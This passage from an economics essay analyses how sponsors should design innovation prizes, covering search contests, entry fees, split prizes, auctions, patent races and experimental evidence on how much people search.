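The reason is that a player draws again only after her earlier draws have failed. Most draws follow a failure when there are two players, whereas ten players who draw once each all do so without knowing the others' results. By the same logic, one searcher would do better than two, but a lone contestant would win with her first result and stop searching.

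With exponential values of mean 1 and a search cost of 0.01, the efficient prize is 1 for any number of competitors up to a hundred. Two competitors achieve a net gain of 4.41, and a hundred who draw once each achieve 4.19. This loss of 0.22 is only slightly larger than the loss from halving the prize for two competitors, so inviting too many people is not a disastrous mistake if the sponsor sets the right prize.

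### Short deadlines and rare successes

Two competitors can replace a larger field only if they have time to make the extra draws. Suppose the deadline leaves each competitor time for only one draw, at a cost of 0.1. With uniform values, two competitors are still best. With exponential values, the best number is nine or ten. With the Pareto distribution from the earlier examples, it is 78, which raises the net gain from 2.47 with two competitors to 7.88.

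Allowing two draws each and recall narrows the difference but doesn't remove it (exponential values with mean 1, c = 0.1, counting only search costs):

| Competitors | Planner's threshold quantile | Efficient prize | Average best result | Total search cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 8.47 | 2.07 | 0.38 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 3.86 | 2.43 | 0.56 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 2.30 | 2.68 | 0.74 | 1.94 |
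| 5 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 0.90 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 1.05 | 2.95 | 0.99 | 1.96 |

Five competitors work best here, and they need a much smaller prize than two do. A good first draw is much less likely to win against four rivals than against one, so a smaller prize is enough to make a second draw worthwhile.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that, with Pareto distributions, for any given number of competitors, a larger number is better if the distribution's tail is heavy enough, meaning that very large finds are likely enough. As the tail approaches the point at which the mean becomes infinite, nearly all of the expected value comes from one exceptionally valuable find, which each draw is equally likely to produce. The value of a contest is then roughly proportional to the number of draws its players can make. Each extra competitor adds a few more draws, and the others cannot make up for them by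 being more selective. The longer the deadline, the heavier the tail must be to justify a third competitor.

They illustrate this with Operation Warp Speed, which funded several Covid vaccines in parallel under extreme time pressure, and CRISPR gene editing, which came from small groups with long time horizons. Both examples fit the pattern but don't test it. Warp Speed, for instance, paid for research as it went along, so it supports searching in parallel more than it supports offering a prize.

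### Charging for entry and choosing the entrants

Taylor's argument for restricting entry doesn't always hold under a deadline, but restricting entry is often still better. In the exponential contest above, a prize of 1.49 would attract fourteen firms if anyone could enter, and the net gain would fall from 1.97 to about 1.82.

In the uniform contest with two draws each, the efficient prize of 0.301 left the two competitors a combined profit of 0.045. If the sponsor charges each of them half of that as an entry fee, its net gain rises from 0.438 to 0.483, the entire surplus from the contest, so it has no reason to prefer the smaller prize that leads to undersearch. The fee also keeps out a third firm, which would otherwise expect to make less than 0.001.

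Ozdenoren and Erkurt sum up Taylor's design advice as "aim short", meaning that the sponsor should induce a threshold below the first-best one. The uniform example supports this advice. A lone searcher with full information should hold out for 0.553, but two rivals with two draws each should hold out for only 0.280. A sponsor worried that the best result won't be good enough can also add competitors, which gives it more independent chances of an exceptional result without anyone having to be choosier.

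Taylor assumes identical firms, whereas Fullerton and McAfee let research costs differ between firms, add a fixed cost of taking part, and have each firm choose its number of draws in advance. They study the sponsor's cost, net of entry fees, of obtaining a given total number of draws. If the firms are identical, the fees recover all their profits, so the sponsor ends up paying for the draws plus one fixed cost per firm. Two firms are then cheapest, but only because two is the smallest number that can compete.

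When costs differ, a third firm also reduces what the sponsor can charge for entry. Suppose three firms have costs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12 per draw, with no fixed costs, and the sponsor wants ten draws. With the two lowest-cost firms, it must offer a prize of 1.50. It can charge each firm an entry fee of 0.167, the weaker firm's expected profit, so its net cost is 1.17. With all three firms, a prize of 1.35 is enough, but the entry fee falls to 0.017, the most the weakest firm would pay, and the net cost is 1.30. Fullerton and McAfee prove that admitting two firms costs the sponsor least whenever the ratio of the last admitted firm's cost to the average cost of all admitted firms does not fall as more firms enter.

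The sponsor may not know which two firms those are, and an ordinary auction for places may not identify them. Suppose the sponsor admits the two highest bidders and charges both the highest losing bid. A firm should then bid what a place is worth to it when it only just gets in, when the other entrant has a lower cost than its own. A lower cost makes a place worth more to the firm, but it also means that this rival is stronger. If costs are spread evenly upward from zero, the two effects cancel and, apart from fixed costs, every firm bids about 11 percent of the prize, so the sponsor can't tell from the bids which firms have the lowest costs. According to Fullerton and McAfee, low-cost firms bid more only if c·h(c)/H(c) falls as c rises, where H is the distribution of costs among firms and h is its density.

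The auction fails more completely if the firms already have their designs and can't do more research. A firm that barely gets in then has the worst design admitted, so its place is worth nothing. Every firm would want to bid zero, but that can't be an equilibrium either, because a tiny bid would then secure a place.

Che and Gale also favor two firms, but they assume that the sponsor charges no entry fees and that quality depends on effort and not on luck, so extra firms add no chance of a lucky find. In Terwiesch and Xu's (2008) model, results depend on both effort and chance. As Ozdenoren and Erkurt recount, adding a contestant to this model weakens everyone's incentive to work but gives the sponsor another independent attempt. Having few competitors therefore looks best when the existing ones could make that attempt themselves or when chance plays no part, but neither condition holds when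 time is short and results vary widely.

### Several prizes

A sponsor could also divide the reward, for example by giving the runner-up a share. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that with unlimited draws, only the average prize and the prize for last place affect how hard competitors search.

A result exactly at the common threshold is certain to come last, so a player who stops on it receives the last-place prize, L. If she searches on until she finds an acceptable result, she is equally likely to finish in any position, so she expects the average prize, A. Searching on costs c/p on average, where p is the acceptance probability. At the threshold the two options are worth the same, so

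A − c/p = L, which gives p = c/(A − L)

With three players, a search cost of 0.1 and a total prize budget of 1, a single prize of 1 makes everyone accept only the top 30 percent of results. Splitting the budget 0.6 and 0.4 between the top two has the same effect, as does giving them 0.5 each, even though the players then compete only to avoid coming last. If the split is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, last place also earns a prize. The players then accept the top 75 percent and spend a total of 0.4 instead of 1, and each expects a profit of 0.2.

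With two competitors, the runner-up also finishes last, so only the difference between the two prizes affects how much they search. If the utilities had given $10 million of their $30 million to the loser, leaving $20 million for the winner, the model would predict the same amount of search as for a single prize of $10 million.

A consolation prize can therefore correct for a budget that is too large. In the uniform example with two players, a single prize of 1 leads to a net loss of 0.067. Paying 0.629 to the winner and 0.371 to the loser reduces the difference between the prizes to the efficient 0.258 and turns the loss into a net gain of 0.484. But the sponsor still pays 1, so the competitors receive the whole benefit.

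Under a deadline, the division of the prize money among the higher places does matter. With three players, two draws each and a cost of 0.1, a single prize of 1 puts the threshold at quantile 0.70. Two prizes of 0.5 lower it to 0.49, because a mediocre result now has a good chance of placing at least second.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, study tournaments in which players choose their effort and a random shock then alters their results. In these tournaments, a single prize produces the most effort if the shocks have light tails, but sharing the prize becomes better if the tails are heavy. The tail has no such effect in a search contest with unlimited draws, because players decide when to stop based on rank. Advice about dividing prizes in one kind of contest therefore doesn't apply to the other.

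### Firms with several searchers

Whirlpool and Frigidaire presumably each had more than one engineer at work. Ozdenoren and Erkurt model M firms that employ N searchers each. Every firm sets a common threshold for its own searchers and pays all their costs, and the firm with the best result wins the prize. If each draw costs c and the prize is W, a searcher accepts a draw with probability

p = cM(NM − 1) / (W(M − 1))

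Two firms with two searchers each, competing for a prize of 1 at a cost of 0.1 per draw, accept the top 60 percent of draws. They spend 0.67 in total, and each keeps a sixth of the prize. Four independent competitors would accept only the top 40 percent and spend the whole prize. With uniform values, the independents find a slightly better result (0.92 against 0.88), but its value minus total search spending is -0.08, compared with 0.21 for the two firms.

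The firms search less because an improvement by one of their searchers may only beat a colleague's result that would have won anyway, in which case the firm pays for the improvement and gains nothing. With very large teams, total spending falls toward (M − 1)/M of the prize, where M is the number of firms, or half the prize for two firms. Identical firms that fix their number of draws in advance spend the same share, for a similar reason.

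The profit depends on searchers not sharing what they find. If a firm's engineers reported every result and stopped as soon as one of them succeeded, the firm would act like a single player with unlimited draws. Two such firms would compete away the entire prize. Better coordination within each firm would therefore avoid duplicated work but lower the firms' profits.

### Paying the winner's lead

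All these arrangements still require the sponsor to choose the size of the prize, and the right size depends on a distribution the sponsor may not know. A fixed prize is efficient when it equals the average winning margin. The sponsor could instead pay the winner her actual lead over the runner-up.

The answer can be derived from Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model by combining the equilibrium argument with the planner's rule, though they do not state it themselves. Suppose all players use the threshold b and have unlimited draws. A player with a result exactly at b is ahead of nobody, so they would earn nothing by stopping. As with a fixed prize, continuing to search must then also be worth zero, so the expected reward from one more draw must equal its cost.

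Another draw pays a competitor only if it beats all her rivals' results, and she then receives the difference between her draw and the best rival result. This difference is also the amount by which the draw improves the overall best result. Her expected reward from another draw therefore equals the expected improvement, and setting this equal to the cost of the draw gives the planner's stopping rule.

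In the uniform example with two players and a cost of 0.1 per draw, both players keep drawing until they get at least 0.225, even though the sponsor hasn't calculated that threshold. The sponsor pays an average of 0.258, which is the efficient prize, and the net gain is 0.484. The players still need to know the distribution and the cost of a draw, because they decide when to stop.

There is a more general way to see why this works. A player's reward minus her costs can be written as

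(best of all results − everyone's costs) − (best of the rivals' results − the rivals' costs)

She can't change the second bracket, so whatever is best for her is also best for the whole group, given how the others search. This is also true under a deadline. With exponential values and two draws each, a fixed prize had to be 8.47 to get players to use the planner's threshold. Paying the lead gets them to use the same threshold for an average payment of 1.16, because a player who replaces a good result with a better one is paid for the difference.

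Even so, a sponsor that cannot charge entry fees may not want to pay the lead. In that contest it would receive an entry worth 2.07 and pay 1.16, which leaves 0.92 after rounding. A fixed prize of about 0.33 would leave it 1.45, although the competitors would search too little. If it could charge each competitor 0.39 in advance, paying the lead would leave it 1.69. The fixed prize of 8.47 could also leave it 1.69, but only with an entry fee of about 4 per competitor.

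### Auctions after the research

Paying the winner directly for its lead over the runner-up requires someone to establish what both entries are worth. The sponsor has an incentive to exaggerate the value of the runner-up's entry to reduce the payment, and courts can't check the claim.

An auction held after the research avoids this problem. *Prizes and Lemons* (Ding and Wolfstetter, 2009) describes a scoring auction, in which each firm submits its innovation and a price, and the buyer scores each offer by its value minus that price. In the second-score version, the highest score wins and the buyer pays the price that would lower the winner's score to the second-highest. Because research costs are already sunk, each firm does best to ask a price of zero, which makes its score equal the full value of its innovation. If the innovations are worth 0.9 and 0.7, the winner receives 0.2, the difference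 between them.

This version has the same weakness as paying the lead directly, since the payment depends on values that outsiders can't verify. In the first-score version, the buyer pays the winner her asking price. The buyer has no reason to misreport because it takes the offer it likes best. Ding and Wolfstetter show that each party earns the same average profit in both versions when, as in their model, quality comes from a random draw and firms then choose only their price.

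In the uniform search contest, where both players search until they find a result of at least 0.225, each player asks for half the amount by which her result exceeds that threshold. A player with a result of 0.9 asks for 0.34, which is her average lead over a rival she beats. The better result always wins, and the average payment is again 0.258. The incentive to search is therefore the same as if the sponsor paid the winner her lead over the loser.

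For this to work, the sponsor must be able to judge how much money each submitted entry is worth to it, whereas with a fixed prize it only has to pick the best one. The sponsor must also keep its promise to pay the winning price. It does not have to observe effort, costs or rejected draws, and no court has to assess quality.

In *Using Auctions To Reward Tournament Winners*, Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (2002) found in experiments that ending a research tournament with a first-price auction, in which participants bid on both quality and price, generally reduced what the sponsor paid compared with a fixed prize. They emphasize that this could be important for the US Department of Defense. However, lower payments alone don't show that participants searched the right amount, because a sponsor can also pay less by getting less research.

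An auction is not always cheaper, either. *Fixed-prize tournaments versus first-price auctions in innovation contests* (2005) shows that a buyer who can't charge entry fees may prefer a fixed prize when research results are very random, because an auction can leave firms with larger profits. Suppose two firms draw once each at a cost of 0.1. A fixed prize of 0.2 is enough for both to enter. In an auction, the winner would receive 0.33 on average if values are uniform and 1 if they are exponential with a mean of 1.

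Entry fees can recover that difference, but only from firms that have no other way to profit from their inventions. In the 1860s the billiard firm Phelan & Collander offered $10,000 for a substitute for ivory. John Wesley Hyatt developed celluloid in response, but instead of claiming the prize he patented it in 1869 and licensed it for film, dental plates and other products. A fixed prize may therefore attract only mediocre inventions, while inventors take the best ones elsewhere.

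Although an auction pays more for a better invention, Ding and Wolfstetter find that if the buyer can't commit to refusing later offers, the best fixed-prize tournament is at least as profitable for the buyer as the best auction, and sometimes more so. In their model, a firm that stays outside the contest and turns out to have the better invention can still sell it to the buyer, and the two split the gain equally. A firm that has already entered the auction would rather submit its invention and collect the whole gain. But a firm that hasn't yet entered can avoid the entry fee by staying out, so the buyer has to keep the fee low. A fixed prize can work without a fee if it is large enough that even a firm with an excellent invention prefers to submit it. The inventions in the model have no value to anyone but the buyer, so the comparison leaves out the outside market that gave Hyatt so many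 options.

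## When the prize goes to the first success

In a search contest, the best result wins no matter how long it took to find. Patents and scientific credit usually go to whoever succeeds first, and a rival who arrives a month later with a slightly better version may get nothing. Competitors in such a race choose how fast to work rather than a threshold, so a badly chosen prize can make them work too fast or too slowly.

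The standard models of these races date from around 1980. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for its research at the outset. In Lee and Wilde's 1980 reformulation, which has the same main title, firms pay as they go until one of them succeeds. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, find that competition in research can push innovation beyond the socially best level, and that research in a market may proceed too fast while involving too little risk.

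### How fast a firm works

This version of the model follows Lee and Wilde. Each of N firms chooses a success rate x. A firm with a rate of 0.5 per year would succeed after two years on average if it worked alone. Working at rate x costs k(x) per year, and each increase in the rate costs more than the last. Firms discount the future at rate r. The first firm to succeed wins the prize W and ends the race.

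Let V be a firm's continuation value and a the combined success rate of its rivals. The annual return on V has to equal what the firm expects from a year of racing:

rV = x(W − V) − aV − k(x)

The firm gains W − V if it wins, because winning also ends a race that was worth V to it. It loses V if a rival wins. The speed that makes the right side largest satisfies

k′(x) = W − V

so the firm speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals the gain from winning now instead of racing on.

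Past failures don't change a firm's chances, so V stays the same for as long as the race lasts, as it did for a searcher with unlimited draws. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that a contest like this is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, divide the work into two stages so that a firm can get ahead. The leader then works harder than the follower, and both work harder still if the follower catches up.

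### Why the full value is too large a prize

Let B be the value of a success to society and S the value of the whole race, counting every firm's costs. A planner who sets one speed for all N firms solves

rS = Nx(B − S) − Nk(x), which gives k′(x) = B − S

If the winner is paid everything the invention is worth, so that W equals B, all the firms work too fast. The firms' profits then add up to the value of the race, so S equals NV. Each firm compares the cost of speed with B − V, whereas the planner would compare it with B − NV. The difference, (N − 1)V, is what the other firms lose when the race ends, and the winner ignores that loss.

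Suppose there are two firms, B is 1, r is 0.1 and k(x) is x²/2, so that doubling the speed quadruples the annual cost. With a prize of 1, the firms' condition becomes 1.5x² − 0.9x − 0.1 = 0, and each works at a rate of about 0.70. The planner's condition becomes x² + 0.1x − 0.1 = 0, and the best rate is about 0.27. The prize that brings about this rate is 0.37:

| Prize | Each firm's success rate | Average wait (years) | Discounted benefit | Discounted cost | Net value |
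|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.754 | 0.058 | 0.696 |
| 0.37 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.730 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 0.878 | 0.158 | 0.720 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.933 | 0.325 | 0.608 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.4 | 0.965 | 0.658 | 0.307 |

Raising the prize from 0.37 to 1 brings the invention forward by a little over a year. This adds 0.089 to its discounted value and 0.211 to the cost of getting it.

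The efficient prize is far below 1 because the race would still be worth 0.73 if nobody succeeded today, so a success today adds only 0.27. The winner also gives up her own prospects in the race, worth 0.10, and the prize has to cover both amounts. The reasoning is similar for a search contest, where the efficient prize equals the winner's average lead over the runner-up.

These two firms keep some profit, unlike identical searchers with unlimited draws. A sponsor who doesn't count that profit nets 0.53 at the efficient prize. A prize of about 0.19 would net the sponsor 0.60, but the firms would then work too slowly.

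### More rivals

A lone firm that receives the full value has no rival to harm, so it works at the right speed. Adding firms widens the gap between what competitors do and what they should do (B = 1, r = 0.1):

| Firms | Rate of each at a prize of 1 | Planner's rate | Efficient prize | Net value at a prize of 1 | Net value at the efficient prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.642 | 0.642 |
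| 2 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.608 | 0.730 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.572 | 0.773 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.521 | 0.868 |

Each new rival lowers a firm's continuation value, so the firm has less to lose by ending the race and works faster. The planner would have every firm slow down, because several firms working slowly cost less than one working fast. For the same reason, ten firms are better than two if the sponsor resets the prize, although two competitors were best in a search contest without a deadline. A fixed cost of taking part would limit this advantage.

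The effect of rivals depends on when the firms pay. In Loury's version, firms pay for their research at the start and save nothing if somebody else wins, so a new rival makes a large investment less attractive. If each firm in the example paid x²/2 once, at the start, a third firm would lower each firm's rate from 0.50 to 0.46.

### Making the winner pay the losers

Rasmusen (1987), in *Excessive Productive Search*, credits Dale Mortensen's 1982 article on "mating, racing, and related games" with the general principle that when one person's actions change the opportunities of others, efficiency usually requires a tax or a subsidy. Under Mortensen's rule for a race, the winner compensates the losers.

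In the two-firm example, the winner would receive 1 and pay its rival 0.365, the value to the rival of still being in the race, which leaves the winner with 0.635. Staying in the race is also worth 0.365 to the winner, so it gains 0.27 by winning and works at the planner's speed. (The payment is close to the efficient prize of 0.37 only by coincidence.) Both firms would accept this rule before starting, because each expects 0.365 from the race under it, compared with 0.304 when the winner keeps everything.

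A weakness of the rule is that it pays losers. A firm that did no work could still expect 0.27 while its rival kept working, so outsiders would try to pass as competitors, and someone would have to keep a list of the genuine ones.

Taxes avoid that problem. In Rasmusen's own model, workers search for a limited supply of good jobs, and a worker who takes one forces the others to search longer. A tax on either taking a good job or time spent searching can correct this. In the race, a tax of 0.63 on a winner who receives 1 has the same effect as cutting the prize to 0.37.

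### What the sponsor has to know

To calculate the efficient prize of 0.37, the sponsor needs to know the value of the invention, the number of firms and the cost of research. If research cost half as much at every speed, the efficient prize would fall to 0.28.

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, treats the choice between patents, prizes and research contracts as a problem of this kind. As *Prizes vs Patents* summarizes it, a prize requires the sponsor to know what the invention is worth, and a contract requires it to know what the research costs. A patent requires neither, because inventors choose their own projects and the market reveals the value, but it lets the inventor charge a monopoly price. Patents therefore look best when the sponsor knows little, and prizes or contracts when it can judge value easily, as with a vaccine against a well-studied disease. In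 Wright's model, none of the three achieves the best possible outcome.

A patent seldom earns its holder the full social value of the invention. *Prizes vs Patents* cites a calculation by Michael Kremer that new drugs are worth 2.7 times the profit of a monopolist who charges everyone the same price. That monopolist collects 37 percent of the value, which happens to match the efficient prize in the two-firm example. Kremer proposed in 1998 that governments buy patents for a multiple of their private value and put most of them in the public domain. That would end monopoly pricing, but in the example a multiple of 2.7 would also restore the prize of 1 and the excessive speed that comes with it.

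The example may not be typical, however, because it leaves out what later inventors learn from a discovery without paying for it. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, review estimates of the returns to research for society and for the firms that fund it. The social returns are much higher, at least twice the private ones in one well-known study, even after allowing for races and for products that merely take a rival's customers. The overinvestment result is a good reason not to pay a winner the full value of her invention, but it is weak evidence that firms do too much research under the current patent system.

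### Stopping before the answer is right

So far we have assumed that all successes are equally good and that working faster only makes them come sooner. But if nobody checks the result before awarding the prize, a competitor can also save time by checking her own work less. Darwin complained that naming species after whoever first described them encouraged biologists to do "hasty and careless work."

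Tiokhin and Derex (2019) studied this in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, an experiment with 260 students at Arizona State University. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles and had to guess whether more of them were yellow or blue underneath. The split was 8 to 17, 10 to 15 or 12 to 13. A student could uncover one tile per second and guess at any time, after which the next grid appeared. A correct guess earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, with each point worth 15 cents.

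Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played the same grids against the recorded performance of an earlier solo player. If that player had guessed correctly and sooner, the student's guess did not count, whether right or wrong.

Let p be a student's chance of guessing correctly and q her opponent's. Her expected score on a grid is

- 2p − 1 if she guesses first
- (2p − 1)(1 − q) if she guesses second

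Against an opponent who is right 80 percent of the time, a student who uncovers every tile and guesses second is certain of the answer but expects only 0.2 points. If she guesses first with a 75 percent chance of being right, she expects 0.5. A careful opponent therefore gives her a reason to hurry. Against an opponent who guesses at random after one second, she does better to uncover every tile, because the opponent will be wrong half the time.

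Competition led students to uncover 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95 percent interval 2.4 to 5.0), and their accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. In another version of the game, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could also beat an opponent by calculating faster. Competition led them to uncover 3.1 fewer tiles, and accuracy again fell by 7 points. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made them calculate faster. Their test was formally inconclusive, though further analysis favored no effect. Earlier experiments had found that competition increases effort, but their participants usually had only one way to get ahead. These students could also guess sooner, which may have been easier than calculating faster.

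It is harder to say whether the competing students stopped *too* soon. There was no sign that they earned less per minute than solo players, even though they received nothing when a faster opponent was right. Perhaps the solo players had been uncovering more tiles than was worth their time. The opponents were recordings, so they couldn't hurry in response. In science, however, a wrong answer does more harm than the loss of one point to the person who gave it, because other researchers may build on it. In the experiment, no grid depended on the answer to another.

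A smaller prize for being first or a larger reward for coming second would reduce the pressure to hurry. The journals *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have tried rewarding second place with "scoop protection," which lets researchers publish a finding even if the same journal has already published an identical one. This works somewhat like Mortensen's compensation, except that it comes from the journal instead of the winner.

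### Secrets between rivals

Competitors in a race also learn things that they keep from one another. *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2007) models two firms pursuing a line of research with the same unknown success rate. Each firm receives a private signal about that rate, then pays a fixed cost per year until somebody succeeds or the firm quits for good. The firms can't change their speed, so the overinvestment described above can't occur. The benchmark is a team that pools both signals, runs both laboratories and closes them at the same time.

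Suppose that a success is worth 10, each firm pays 1 a year, and the two signals together imply a success rate of 0.15 a year per firm. Each firm's work brings in 1.5 a year on average, so both should continue. But one firm, whose own signal was discouraging, estimates the rate at 0.08, expects to earn 0.8 a year, and quits. It knows that its rival is still racing, but not how strong the rival's evidence is.

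The remaining firm can't work twice as fast to make up for this, so the average wait doubles from 3.3 to 6.7 years. If delay costs nothing, society loses nothing, because it pays half as much each year for twice as long. The race is worth 3.3 either way. At a discount rate of 10 percent, however, the value of the race falls from 2.5 to 2.0, and discounted research spending falls from 5 to 4. (These figures treat 0.15 as the true rate and ignore the chance that the second firm later gives up as well.)

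Secrecy can also have the opposite effect. If the two signals are similar, each firm takes the other's presence as a sign that the other knows something encouraging, and both stay too long. When one quits, the other realizes that the evidence was worse than it had thought, and it may quit immediately and regret not quitting earlier. Moscarini and Squintani prove that firms do too little research on average if the planner is impatient enough. This holds even when the winner receives the full social value of the invention, the same prize that led to overinvestment when firms could choose their speed.

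Publishing every result wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Moscarini and Squintani point to models in which rivals see each other's findings but still often do too little research, because each would rather let the others run the experiments.

### Choosing which race to enter

In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016), scientists can also stay out of the race to solve a famous problem and continue with their ordinary work. They differ in "scientific capital," which covers their ability, staff and equipment. A scientist who joins the race wins with probability equal to her share of the total capital in it.

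In their example, three linguists consider trying to decode a set of Paleolithic symbols. Alice has a capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. The solution is worth 20 to whoever finds it, and entering costs each of them 4. The ordinary work that the racers give up is worth 5 in total however many of them enter, because a larger group gives up more per year but finishes sooner. A scientist with share s of the capital therefore expects 15s − 4:

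| Who enters | Alice | Bob | Carol | Average time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Alice and Bob | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Alice and Carol | 6.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| All three | 3.9 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.26 |

There are two equilibria, one in which Alice and Bob enter and one in which Alice and Carol enter. Bergstrom and colleagues consider the first more plausible, because Carol would lose more by entering against Alice and Bob than Bob would by entering against Alice and Carol.

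Bob gains 1 by joining Alice, but she loses 5. The difference of 4 is his cost of entry, and in return society gets only a solution 0.17 time units sooner. His entry is therefore wasteful unless each unit of delay costs society at least 24. If each unit costs more than 57, as it might in an epidemic, Carol should enter too, but she stays out because she would lose 0.8. The same reward can thus attract too many scientists to one problem and too few to a more urgent one.

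Rivals may also crowd into the same method. In *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, Das and Klein (2020) model two firms in a patent race that choose between a traditional method and an innovative one that may not work. The firms duplicate more work on the innovative method than they would as a cartel, unless there is no patent protection or both are equally able to exploit that method. In the model of Bavly and colleagues, players search different locations for a prize. Some equilibrium is socially best if each player ranks the locations she might search alone in the same order as society does, and prefers searching any of them alone to joining others elsewhere or not searching. Their main result leaves search costs out of society's payoff, which makes sense for a vaccine in a pandemic but not for most research.

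Unlike most firms, scientists often publish partial results, because they get some credit for them. Publishing these results would help solve a problem faster if everyone had to keep working on it. But Bergstrom and colleagues show that it can slow progress when scientists are free to leave. Some will take the credit for the easy stages and then drop out, although they would have stayed to the end if they could have published only the full solution.

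## What experiments and field data show

Experimenters can check whether people in a search contest stop at a threshold, whether a larger prize makes them search more, and whether they make as many draws as the equilibrium predicts. Oversearch is harder to identify because it also depends on what better results are worth to the sponsor. People may make fewer draws than the equilibrium predicts and still search more than a planner would want, or the other way around.

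### Do people stop at a threshold?

Fullerton and colleagues tested Taylor's model with 103 undergraduates at the University of New Mexico. In each round, a student could buy up to a fixed number of random draws, each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 999. The highest number in her group won a prize. She knew how many rivals she had but could not see their screens, and she joined a new group every round. The five versions of the experiment differed in the number of competitors, the number of draws allowed and the size of the prize.

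The equilibrium threshold is hard to calculate, so students might have followed a simpler rule, such as always taking three draws. Fullerton and colleagues' *An Experimental Investigation of Research Tournaments* (1999) presents such rules as the main alternative to the theory. Most students behaved as if they had a threshold, but some held out for more than the equilibrium predicts and others settled for less.

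Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026), in *Procuring New Ideas*, applied a stricter test to 324 students at the University of Hamburg. Students competed in pairs over two stages and could make one draw, a whole number from 1 to 10, in each. A student passed the test if she generally paid for a second draw after low first draws and stopped after high ones, with the two sets of first draws overlapping by no more than one point. When students saw only their own results, about half passed. Among those who passed, the average threshold between drawing again and stopping rose from 3.3 at the smallest prize to 6.7 at the largest.

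Hudja and colleagues also found that people stop less sharply than the theory predicts. In their experiment, 96 Purdue University students competed in pairs for $10 and could make up to ten draws at $1 each. This is the contest with a threshold of 12.16, so nobody with a score above 15 should draw again. In the second period, however, 28 percent of the leaders and 40 percent of the trailing students with such scores drew again, without knowing whether they were ahead. About a fifth of the students with lower scores didn't draw, which is more than the equilibrium predicts.

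### How many draws people make

These mistakes largely cancelled out. A pair made 8.50 draws on average, very close to the predicted 8.36. Hudja and colleagues also ran contests with a public leaderboard, which showed the best score so far, and recruited another 172 students for four-player contests with a prize of $30:

| Contest | Most draws possible | Equilibrium draws | Students' draws |
|---|---|---|---|
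| Two players, own results only | 20 | 8.36 | 8.50 |
| Two players, leaderboard | 20 | 6.34 | 7.54 |
| Four players, own results only | 40 | 26.17 | 18.83 |
| Four players, leaderboard | 40 | 21.40 | 14.93 |

The four-player groups made 28 to 30 percent fewer draws than predicted. Without a leaderboard, each player in equilibrium accepts only the top 10 percent of results, but the students drew about as often as players who accept the top 18.5 percent would.

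Risk aversion probably explains part of the shortfall. In another task, students chose between a safe amount and an even chance of $10, and those who preferred safe amounts also drew less often in the contests. A third task measured the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to keep spending because one has already spent. Students paid $5 to start a project worth $7.50 when finished, then chose how much more they would pay to finish it. Those willing to pay more than $7.50 made more draws in the four-player contests, mainly when they were behind, but not in the two-player contests.

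Fullerton and colleagues found slightly fewer draws than predicted in four of the five versions of their experiment. The exception combined many competitors with a long contest. They attribute this exception to differences between students, because in a long contest the students who search most have time to make up for those who search little.

Suppose half the players accept any result in the top 40 percent and the other half accept only the top 10 percent. With unlimited draws, the first group averages 2.5 draws and the second 10, for an overall average of 6.25. If everyone accepted the top 25 percent instead, the average would be 4. With a limit of two draws, the average is 1.75 in both cases. Differences between players can therefore raise total search in a long contest even if the average player has the right acceptance probability. But the four-player contests at Purdue also allowed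 ten draws each, and search still fell well short of the prediction, so other factors can outweigh this effect.

The Hamburg experiment gives the clearest evidence on how the size of the prize affects search. A second draw cost 10 points, and the prize was 20, 40 or 100 points. Bossard and colleagues' regression estimates show that students who saw only their own results paid for a second draw about 40 percent of the time when the prize was 20, 45 percent when it was 40 and 60 percent when it was 100. The equilibrium rates are roughly 0, 40 and 65 percent.

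A larger prize brought more search, but the effect was much weaker than predicted because students searched so much for the smallest prize. Even a student whose first draw was a 1 had no good reason to draw again for a prize of 20 points. If her rival stopped, a second draw would cost her 10 points and raise her chance of winning by 45 percentage points, which was worth only 9 points.

### Fewer draws than predicted, and still too many

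Neither Hudja and colleagues nor Bossard and colleagues say what a better winning result would be worth to a sponsor. Without that value, an experiment can test the equilibrium prediction but not whether competitors oversearch.

Suppose that each point of the winning score in the Purdue experiment were worth $1. The efficient prize and the planner's number of draws then follow from the conditions for contests with a deadline (own results only):

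| Players | Prize | Efficient prize | Planner's draws | Equilibrium draws | Students' draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 | $9.20 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 4 | $30 | $8.00 | 8.0 | 26.2 | 18.8 |

The two-player contest would be almost perfectly efficient. In the four-player contest, the prize would be nearly four times too large. The students' reluctance to draw would have reduced the waste, but they would still have made more than twice as many draws as they should have.

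If a point were worth $4 instead, the efficient prize for four players would be about $44 and the planner would want 30 draws, so the same 18.8 draws would be far too few. They would be about right if a point were worth $2.35, assuming all the students used the same threshold.

Fullerton and colleagues report that their tournaments were highly efficient, but they judged efficiency by whether a fixed prize can obtain research of a given quality at the lowest cost. A tournament can do well by that standard even if the quality is too high.

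### Why people don't always overspend

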